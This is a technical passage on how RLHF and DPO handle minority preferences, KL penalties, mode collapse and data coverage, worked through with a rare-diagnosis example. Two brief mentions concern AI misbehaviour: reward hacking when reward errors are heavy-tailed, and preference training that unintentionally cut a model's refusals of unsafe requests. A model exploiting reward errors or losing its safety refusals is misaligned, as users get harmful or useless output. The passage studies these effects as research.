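Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study how much a minority loses when its preferences go into a pooled reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of each response, and that developers have enough data to fit the weights exactly. For a group that makes up a share η of the raters, the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own is at least

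ε(1 − η) / (4D)

D is an upper limit on the size of the features. ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and must be positive for the result to hold. A second bound shows that the loss carries over to the tuned policy. The *alignment gap* is the best value of the KL-penalised objective under the group's own reward minus the value the pooled policy achieves. Its lower bound also grows with ε(1 − η), so the guaranteed loss is largest for small, distinctive groups.

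Suppose 80% of raters choose A over B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the pooled policy gives A with probability 0.74. The majority would want 0.90 and the minority 0.10. The alignment gap is 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The limit is real, but part of it has little to do with the reward model. If the policy has no information about who is asking, it can give only one distribution of answers to a prompt, which cannot be optimal for two groups that want different distributions. With separate reward models, developers could see the conflict and choose a different compromise, but some group would still have an alignment gap.

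The experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* suggest that a reward model's accuracy for a minority can drop quickly as the majority grows. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices correctly. This fell to 48.8% when the first group had twice as many raters, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it had ten times as many. The groups were artificial, so the drop may be smaller in real populations whose preferences overlap more.

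### When pooling is a reasonable choice

Combining raters' votes makes sense when one answer is correct and raters are more often right than wrong. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of choosing the correct diagnosis and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Keeping a separate reward for the 40% who were wrong, who are a minority only by vote count, would preserve their mistakes.

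This defence fails when most raters make the same mistake, and adding a few specialists does not fix it. Suppose specialists always choose the rare illness and everyone else chooses it 10% of the time. If one rater in ten is a specialist, the rare illness wins only 19% of its comparisons with the common one. To win most of them, it needs a pool with more than 44% specialists. Someone with only a few specialists should therefore keep the specialists' labels separate or give them more weight.

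Pooling can also fail when all the raters are competent. Suppose a prompt describes a fever but not where the patient lives. Doctors from regions with and without malaria may recommend different tests, and each may be right for their own patients. The prompt has no single correct answer because the right test depends on where the patient lives, so the best response may be to ask. Where raters disagree about values, as in the example of the grieving user, even a complete description of the situation may not produce a single correct answer.

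A dataset with one rater per prompt cannot show which kind of disagreement is present. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled, which makes splits visible. Developers still have to find out whether the smaller side is mistaken, better informed or simply different.

### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove typicality bias or the effects of pooling. However, selecting different pairs can change the result even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

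Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the Bradley-Terry model can fit rare comparisons poorly. Fitting the model minimises the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If one set of scores can match every pair, these weights make no difference with unlimited data. If the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, as often happens with pooled raters, the model fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

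In the dinner example, curry won because the three pairs were equally frequent. If the reference policy instead suggests steak and curry with probability 0.495 each and salad with probability 0.01, most of the informative pairs compare steak with curry, and the fitted model scores steak 0.39 higher. Salad is nobody's first choice, but how often the policy suggests it determines whether steak, the majority's favourite, or curry, the compromise, gets the higher reward. The reward ranking can therefore depend on sampling frequencies that nobody chose.

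Pukdee and colleagues also trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested the models on general instructions. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets were 74% and 75% accurate. A third model reached 78%, even though it learned smaller score gaps, because its training pairs better covered the distinctions in the test. The fourth, trained on pairs from the same source as the test, reached 82%. A reward model that performs well on ordinary prompts may therefore be poor at distinguishing two rare diagnoses if its training pairs never required it to.

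In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same three researchers examine a common way of choosing pairs. Developers sample N responses, have a rater select the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the rest. A larger N widens the score gaps but concentrates comparisons on the best responses, leaving few among the middling ones. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when more responses fall between them in quality. In an experiment on safety data, adding lower-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

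A larger N also makes a rare answer more likely to appear. The rare illness has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a pair and a 1.6% chance among 16 candidates. A specialist would select it whenever it appeared, so it would enter the data as a winner. A rater who did not recognise it would select something else, and if that rater thought it the worst of the 16, it would enter the data as a loser every time. The theory covers only the specialist's case, because it assumes that the person choosing always selects the best response.

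## What the KL penalty protects and what it lets go

A reward model trained on ordinary raters' feedback may score the correct diagnosis 2.2 points below the common one. The training objective weighs this reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective has an exact solution, so if we assume for now that training reaches it, we can calculate whether the penalty preserves the knowledge already in the model.

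### The odds between two answers

In the formula for the optimum, the total Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we divide one response's probability by another's. Taking logarithms gives:

log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

The tuned log-odds between two answers equal the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this identity to work out when training removes variety. The tuned odds are easy to predict because they depend only on the two answers' reference probabilities, their rewards and β. In the diagnosis example, the reference policy favours the common illness over the rare one by 900 to 1, and only the reward difference divided by β can change those odds.

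### Answers that stay at zero or stay rare

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective has the same support as the reference policy, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero and no other answer falls to exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse". It prevents new support gaps but not practical ones, because an answer's probability can still fall too low for it to be sampled in practice.

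How far tuning can lower a response's probability depends on β. If all rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, tuning can change that probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β), according to *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025). If R is 5, a β of 1 limits the change to a factor of 148, but a β of 0.1 allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to constrain tuning in practice.

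If two answers have equal rewards, the second term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two treatments are equally suitable for a patient. The reference policy gives one a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.003, with the rest going to unsuitable treatments. However small β is, the first treatment remains 100 times as likely as the second. Once training has removed the unsuitable treatments, the first rises to 0.990 and the second to 0.0099, so a user who asks once has only about a 1% chance of seeing the second.

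*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this by splitting the penalty into three parts. One part penalizes moving probability between correct and incorrect answers, and the other two penalize rearranging probability within each group. If the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, only the first kind of change can increase it. Making the rarer treatment more common relative to the other would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so their ratio stays the same at the optimum.

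### How β magnifies a reward gap

When rewards differ, the objective divides the difference by β and then exponentiates it. Three cases from the earlier sections show how much this matters:

| β | Majority's share if 60% of raters prefer its answer | Odds of common over rare illness if 90% of raters prefer the common one | Reward advantage the rare illness needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8,100 to 1 | 6.8 |
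| 0.5 | 69% | 72,900 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3.1 trillion to 1 | 0.68 |

The second column is for a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability. With the same raters and reward model, the trained policy reproduces the raters' 60/40 split at β = 1 and nearly eliminates the minority's answer at β = 0.1.

The third column starts from the reference odds of 900 to 1. A reward 2.2 points lower cuts the rare illness's odds by a factor of 9 at β = 1 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. If the second illness scores the same as the common one, a researcher would need about 27,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rare diagnosis at β = 1, and around 10 trillion at β = 0.1.

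Developers often set β lower still. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. The strength of the penalty depends on β relative to the scale of the rewards, since dividing both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. A β of 0.001 is therefore a weaker penalty when rewards range from 0 to 1 than when they range from 0 to 0.01.

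The last column of the table shows that a small β can also help a rare answer. For the rare illness to become as likely as the common one, its reward must be higher by β · ln 900. At β = 1 this is 6.8 points, which in the Bradley-Terry model means winning 99.9% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 it is 0.68 points, or 66% of comparisons, so raters who recognise the correct diagnosis two times out of three would be enough. If they recognised it only one time in ten, the model would almost never give it.

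A smaller β therefore gives more weight to the raters and less to the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate this with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The identity predicts that the preferred answer should switch when β is about 0.132, and in the simulation it switches between 0.15 and 0.10.

With the right reward, the optimal policy under the KL penalty matches the desired distribution exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets the reward for each output to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its reference probability. The reward is therefore positive for outputs the reference policy makes too unlikely and negative for those it makes too likely. To turn the reference policy's 0.001, 0.90 and 0.099 into the specialist's 0.95, 0.04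 and 0.01 at β = 1, the reward must be 6.9 for the rare illness, −3.1 for the common one and −2.3 for the second one.

Setting these rewards requires knowing both the specialist's probabilities and the reference policy's. Raters know neither and only say which of two answers is better. Their preference does not get stronger when the model rarely gives the better answer. A correct ranking is therefore not enough to reach the specialist's distribution, although with a small β it will make the right diagnosis dominant.

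### Deleting an answer costs almost nothing

The penalty also treats removing a rare answer and promoting it very differently. Suppose a policy never names the rare illness and scales up the other two in proportion. Its divergence from the reference policy is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If it names the rare illness half of the time instead and scales the other two down, the divergence is

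0.5 · log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

Promoting the diagnosis incurs a KL penalty about 2,800 times as large as deleting it does, because the divergence is an average over responses from the new policy. A deleted response contributes nothing to that average, so the penalty comes only from the remaining responses becoming slightly more probable.

The exact optimum never deletes an answer, but deleting an unlikely one would lower the objective very little. If the answer has probability p at the optimum, deleting it lowers the objective by −β · log(1 − p), which is roughly βp when p is small. For the rare illness with a reward 2.2 points lower, the loss is about 0.0001 points of reward at β = 1 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at β = 0.1. A training algorithm that works with noisy estimates could not detect such a small loss, so in practice the penalty does almost nothing to keep the answer's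 probability above zero.

Developers also average the penalty over prompts. If one training prompt in 1,000 describes a patient with the rare illness, deleting the correct diagnosis on that prompt adds a millionth of a nat to the average. Anyone monitoring the average divergence for damage will miss a change that small. Averaging doesn't change the exact optimum, because the reward is averaged with the same weights and each prompt's distribution can be optimized separately. But when a real network has to compromise between prompts, a small gain on common cases can outweigh a loss on rare ones.

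### Preference collapse and preference matching

The influence of the reference policy had already led Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, to argue that RLHF misrepresents people's preferences even with a perfect reward model. For questions without a single correct answer, they want the policy to give each answer as often as the fitted preferences favour it:

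π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), with the sum over all responses y′

They call this *preference matching*. With β = 1, RLHF achieves it only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B to answer A, but the reference policy gives A with probability 0.90. The tuned policy still gives A with probability 0.86. Here the majority loses out because the reference policy favored A so strongly.

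In the extreme form, *preference collapse*, the policy practically ignores one side's preference because the reference policy already strongly favored one response. To see how often this might happen, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

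This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. Xiao and colleagues point out that the probability of a particular text falls quickly with its length. A long reply can therefore be millions of times less likely than a short one that takes the same position. To learn how RLHF changes the probability of an opinion, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that express it.

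The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with another term, R(π), that depends on a response's probability. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability must be the same, so

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant

Preference matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this and solving for R gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only form of R that works. Neither the KL penalty nor the other common divergences from a non-uniform reference policy have this form.

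When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B without the reference policy, however, its text became unreadable. Its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it chooses among at each step) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses are nonsense. Even if a billion were sensible, the reward model would have to score them about 88 points above the rest for them to receive half of the probability. Training a reward model only on real replies does not teach it to score them that far above nonsense.

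Something similar would happen with diagnoses. If only the three illnesses existed, preference matching would give the rare one a probability of 5%, a large improvement on 0.1%, even though 90% of raters reject it. But suppose the model could also name 98 other illnesses that raters reject equally often. The rare illness and these 98 would together receive 85% of the probability, because preference matching discards the information in the reference probabilities about which illnesses are plausible.

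Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to responses with a reference probability above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This brought the models' preferences closer to the reward model's. On pairs of sampled responses, the KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The closer match did not bring more variety, as the measured entropy of the replies fell. The replies also became more than twice as long.

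Because of the threshold, the method also does little for very rare answers. With equal rewards and a threshold of 0.05, the common and second illnesses would each move to about 0.50, while the rare one would drop from 0.001 to 0.0005. The method seems better suited to opinions that the reference policy already expresses fairly often.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. Swapping the two policies gives forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over responses from the reference policy instead of the trained one. In the standard account, which Lambert also gives, forward KL encourages a model to cover every mode (peak) of the distribution, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one.

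The penalties for the rare illness partly support this. Forward KL is infinite if the policy deletes the diagnosis, as it is whenever the policy gives zero probability to something the reference policy can produce. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes the same for target distributions in general. Raising the diagnosis's probability from one in a thousand to one half adds only 0.69 nats, a quarter of the penalty under reverse KL. But lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million adds just 0.006 nats, so forward KL rules out a support gap but barely penalizes a practical one.

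GX-Chen and colleagues think the standard account is misleading for language models. It comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The bell curve cannot match both peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it spreads across them or concentrates on one. A large language model is flexible enough to match both, and it will do so under either direction if the target contains both. The direction therefore matters less than whether the reward, reference policy and β together specify a target with two peaks.

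With a forward KL penalty, they show that the optimum is

π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their reference ratio survives here too. As β falls, the probability again concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. The version of the paper that GX-Chen and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 concludes that, in common settings, both penalties tend to specify a target concentrated on a single high-reward region.

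However, the two targets can be very different for an answer that raters have marked down by mistake. If the rare illness scores 2.2 points below both of the others, the two formulas give it these probabilities:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 trillion | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10⁹⁸ | 1 in 220,000 |

Under reverse KL the probability falls exponentially as β shrinks, while under forward KL it eventually falls only in proportion to β. A correct reward also raises the answer's probability more easily under forward KL. If the other two illnesses have equal rewards, the rare one becomes as likely as the common one at a reward advantage of 1.9β, compared with 6.8β under reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains this by showing that a forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with a transformed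 reward, which keeps the order of the answers but stretches the differences among the highest rewards.

In theory, forward KL can even close a support gap. It does not penalize adding answers that the reference policy never gives, so an answer with zero reference probability can enter the optimum if its reward is higher than every existing answer's. If the missing answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0 and β is 0.5, the missing answer receives half of the probability. The answer would still have to be found during training before it could be rewarded.

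Experiments have not settled whether forward or reverse KL works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did significantly better, but its penalty pulled toward a heuristic distribution based on the current policy, not toward a fixed reference policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between divergences as a neglected key to preventing the loss of diversity.

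This appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but each may be right about a different case. If all correct answers receive the same reward, changing the direction of the KL penalty cannot alter their ratios at the optimum. But the direction can determine whether sampling could still find a good answer that has a low reward.

### Rescaling rewards to keep every good answer

If the target is the problem, developers can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation*, or MARA, which sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. Among the responses that pass, it chooses the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every other good response y then receives the reward

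r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The added term exactly offsets a good response's lower reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The two suitable treatments have reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003, so with β at 0.1, the rarer one receives a bonus of 0.1 · ln 100, or 0.46. Each then has a probability of about 0.50. The method needs no separate measure of how different two answers are.

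In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but evidently some settled on 2. The exact optimum can't explain a collapse onto 2, the less likely number, so some of the lost diversity must have come from the training process.

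A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. Before training, ten responses to a question contained an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. The average was 3.88 after training with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL, and 4.62 after MARA with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result is a clear improvement. Both versions of MARA also scored higher than RLOO on a separate reward model, but neither made the responses meaningfully more varied on a measure of semantic similarity.

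GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to models that write chemical formulas for possible drugs. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. MARA found fewer structurally distinct groups, 59 compared with 67, although the results varied considerably between runs. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 molecules and REINVENT found 5,433, with almost no difference in the number of groups. MARA's advantage depended on a tuning parameter, and at some settings REINVENT found more molecules.

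This is not too surprising, since MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not kinds of answer. If there are 1,000 acceptable ways to word the common diagnosis and only ten for the rare one, making all 1,010 equally likely still gives the common diagnosis 99% of the probability. The threshold also relies on the reward. If the raters' mistake leaves the rare diagnosis below the threshold, MARA doesn't help, and a threshold low enough to include it may also include many wrong diagnoses.

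### The case for keeping the penalty

Removing the penalty would not necessarily improve coverage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward concentrates the policy, while the KL penalty opposes this and needs careful tuning. A title that says KL-regularised learning is "designed to mode collapse" is accurate about many of the settings people use, but readers could easily conclude from it, wrongly, that dropping the penalty would prevent the collapse.

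The penalty is most useful for answers that the reward does not distinguish. If the reward model scores only politeness, the optimal policy keeps the three illnesses at their original probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. Without the penalty (β = 0), an equally polite policy that names only the common illness would be just as good as one that names all three.

The penalty also limits the damage from wrong rewards. The raters who underrate the rare illness reduce its odds ninefold at β = 1, which is bad but much better than a factor of billions. How well this works in general depends on how large the errors can get. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily good policies if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common, some policies get arbitrarily high reward without being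 more useful than the starting model.

For example, suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a mistaken score of 10,000. Giving it a probability of 0.001 adds 10 points to the average reward but raises the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats. The penalty barely changes because it depends only on probabilities, not on how implausible the score is.

A strong penalty preserves the reference policy's wrong answers along with its right ones. If the reference policy is correct half of the time, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the optimal policy at β = 1 is still wrong 27% of the time. At β = 0.1 it is wrong about once in 20,000 attempts. When a program can check the answers reliably, there is less reason to guard against a faulty reward, so it makes sense to weaken the penalty.

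Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, uses verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't include the reference policy, and how many of that policy's rare answers the model keeps depends on where training starts, which responses it samples and when it stops.

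## Support mismatch, coverage guarantees and coverage lost during training

Training can reward an answer only if it appears in a dataset or among the model's own samples. Theorists have worked out how much data different methods need when good answers are rare, and how training can make them rarer. Much of this work concerns worst cases in small artificial problems, so neither the guarantees nor the failures carry over directly to language models.

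### Measuring coverage

The *coverage coefficient* compares the policy that a developer wants with the policy that generated the data. It is the largest ratio of their probabilities over all prompts and responses:

coverage coefficient = max π_target(y | x) / π_data(y | x)

In the diagnosis example, the specialist names the rare illness with probability 0.95 and the reference policy names it with probability 0.001, so the coefficient is 950. Larger values mean worse coverage. If the target policy sometimes gives an answer that the data policy never gives, the two have a *support mismatch* and the coefficient is infinite.

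*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that requires coverage of only the best answers, not the target's whole distribution. It defines *response coverage* as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the model's probability of giving an optimal answer, meaning an answer with the highest possible reward. For a single prompt, this is the expected number of samples until an optimal answer appears, so it is 1,000 for the patient with the rare illness. The average can hide such a case. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.90 on each of 999 other prompts, response coverage over all 1,000 prompts is only 2.1.

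Response coverage determines how well *best-of-N sampling* works. This method draws N responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. If an optimal answer has probability p, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 1/(pN). Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is at most the response coverage divided by N. If response coverage is 1,000, then 20,000 samples are enough to keep the failure rate to 5%. For a single prompt, the exact formula gives only about 3,000 samples. The general bound is higher because it has to hold for any mixture of easy and hard prompts. Far fewer than 1,000 samples would usually miss the optimal answer, since the chance of success is roughly pN when N is small.

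Best-of-N also needs a reward that ranks the correct answer first. If the reward model scores the rare illness 2.2 points below the others, best-of-N returns it only when all N samples name it, which becomes less likely as N grows.

### What offline and online training guarantee

DPO usually learns *offline* from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF learns *online*, sampling new responses from the policy during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods need different kinds of coverage, even though they have the same optimum.

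DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that no possible policy is more than C times as likely as the reference policy to give any response. The reference policy must then give every response a probability of at least 1/C. C is 1,000 in the diagnosis example but much larger for real text. There are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, and C is at least 10⁴⁷.

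A small counterexample shows why DPO needs such a strong condition. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only two of them. DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two by only 0.1 points. Their combined probability is then exp(−0.1/β), and the rest, which is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1, goes to the third response, which no rater has seen. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, although DPO's loss is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence. In a real language model the divergence would be finite, because every response has a positive reference probability, but it could still be very large.

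RLHF avoids this because the third response would appear among the policy's own samples and incur the penalty. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues therefore assume only *local coverage*, which bounds the probability ratios of policies within that divergence. In both cases, the guaranteed shortfall in the objective is proportional to the coverage coefficient times the typical reward error on reference responses. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one.

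Local coverage may still be poor. A policy with a divergence of only 1 nat can give a probability of 0.10 to an answer that is 57,000 times less likely under the reference policy. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 100 nats. Always naming the rare illness in the diagnosis example takes only 6.9 nats, so the local and global coefficients are equal there. In this theory, online training helps mostly by ruling out bizarre responses rather than by finding rare correct ones.

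Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss. The penalty is computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. These results support the claim that offline training moves a model further from the reference policy, but they do not measure whether the model could still produce rare, good summaries.

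Online data can also reduce the cost of poor coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, propose collecting feedback in two rounds. The first uses responses from the reference policy to train a rough reward model and a rough policy. The second uses responses from the rough policy, and the final reward model learns from both rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards, the number of samples needed is

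D²/β² + 1/(βε)

where ε is the tolerated shortfall in the objective. D describes how far two candidate reward functions can disagree about a single response, relative to their typical disagreement on the reference policy's responses. If D² is 1,000, β is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, the formula gives 110,000 samples. With a local coverage coefficient of 1,000 instead, the result of Zhao and colleagues multiplies the coefficient by 1/(βε), which gives 10 million.

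D can be small even when a good answer is missing from the data. For example, a reward model might score the rare illness correctly because the illness shares features with diagnoses that raters have judged. This requires one of the candidate reward functions to be exactly right, which is a strong assumption when raters don't recognise the illness.

### When DPO lowers the preferred answer

DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected response's. If training halves the preferred response's probability and divides the rejected response's by ten, the loss still falls, and the probability taken from both goes to other responses. Developers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both responses.

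Song and colleagues explain how this can help. In their example, the model represents each of three responses by two numbers, with one response halfway between the other two. For the headache patient, the responses might be "have a blood test", "come back if it persists" and "take painkillers", with the second in the middle. Each starts with a probability of 33%. Raters never see the blood test, and they prefer "come back if it persists" to "take painkillers". One amount of DPO training that fits this preference changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. The response raters preferred is now less likely, but the probability of the blood test, the best response, has doubled even though it was missing from the data.

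The same mechanism can just as easily cause harm. If the raters instead choose coming back over the blood test, painkillers rise to 67%. In either case, the raters may have chosen reasonably between the two responses they saw. Which third answer gains depends on how the model represents the responses.

Razin and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement* and show that it can make a response with the opposite meaning more likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the problem to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. This is direct evidence from a language model, although they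 chose a setting where both responses in many pairs were refusals. In medical data, pairs of careful replies that differ only in wording might cause the same problem.

### Caution about little-seen answers

A reward model makes larger errors on answers that it has seldom seen, so a developer may want a heavier penalty for promoting them. Suppose the model's root-mean-square error on reference responses is e. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on responses from another policy π is at most

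e · √(Σ π(y | x)² / π_ref(y | x))

The sum under the square root, minus one, is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. For a policy that names the rare illness half the time, the sum is about 250, so the average error could be 16 times as large as on the original data. The KL divergence of that policy is only 2.76, because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself.

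Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If rewards span a range of R, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + R/β at the optimum. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 51, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ under the KL penalty alone.

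This caution provides a guarantee under *single-policy concentrability*: the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the benchmark policy, but not on how well they cover other policies. Song and colleagues note that an earlier, explicitly cautious method had a similar guarantee but was computationally impractical for language models. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee of this kind, because a small KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios.

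However, the chi-squared term holds back correct rare answers as much as incorrect ones. If a perfect reward model scores the rare illness 5 points above the other two and β is 0.1, the KL optimum names it almost every time, while the chi-squared optimum raises its probability from 0.1% to only 4.7%. The extra term also does little to preserve the illness when raters score it 2.2 points too low. The illness is then about 2.7 times as likely as under the KL penalty, where its probability is only about 3 in 10 trillion.

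Chance fluctuations in a dataset can make a poor answer look good or a good answer look bad. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) treat these as separate errors in the analysis behind their method, POWER. In 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, the rare illness appears in about two. Even if raters recognise it 70% of the time, there is a 9% chance that it loses both comparisons. A model that fits the data closely will then give it a very low probability. A wrong answer that also appeared twice could win both comparisons by luck.

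Good answers that look bad are the harder error to correct. Users and raters can object to a wrong answer that training has promoted, but they don't see a good answer that training has suppressed. Caution about rarely seen answers may make this worse. POWER's robust objective addresses poor answers that look good. For good answers that look bad, Rashidinejad and Tian add *dynamic labels*, which change during training so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually stop affecting the model. These labels can keep a rare answer near its starting probability after it loses a few comparisons by chance. They help much less when most raters consistently reject the answer, because the data then contain no sign that the raters are wrong.

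### When an imperfect reward model still helps

A proxy reward model can still be useful if the policy it produces gives the expert's answers fairly often, because experts can then judge that policy's responses. Huang, Li and colleagues show that the KL penalty makes such policies easier to identify. They measure coverage by the average ratio of the expert target's probability to the proxy policy's, over responses from the expert target. For policies whose probability ratios to the reference policy stay within exp(R/β), this average is at most

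1 + κ · (J_expert − J_proxy) / β

J is the value of the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, and κ is roughly exp(2R/β) when that number is large. A policy whose value is close to the expert target's must therefore cover the target well.

Without a KL penalty, a nearly optimal reward does not guarantee good coverage. Suppose one treatment has a reward of 1 and another has 0.99. A policy that always chooses the second falls short by only 0.01, but its coverage is infinitely bad because it never chooses the first. With a penalty, a policy that puts all its probability on one treatment is too far from the reference policy to be nearly optimal.

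The bound is informative only when β is fairly large. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the proxy policy falls short by 0.1, the average ratio is at most 1.9 at β = 1, but the bound rises to about 490 million at β = 0.1. With the weak penalties developers often use, a nearly optimal average reward is weak evidence of whether the model can still give the expert's answer.

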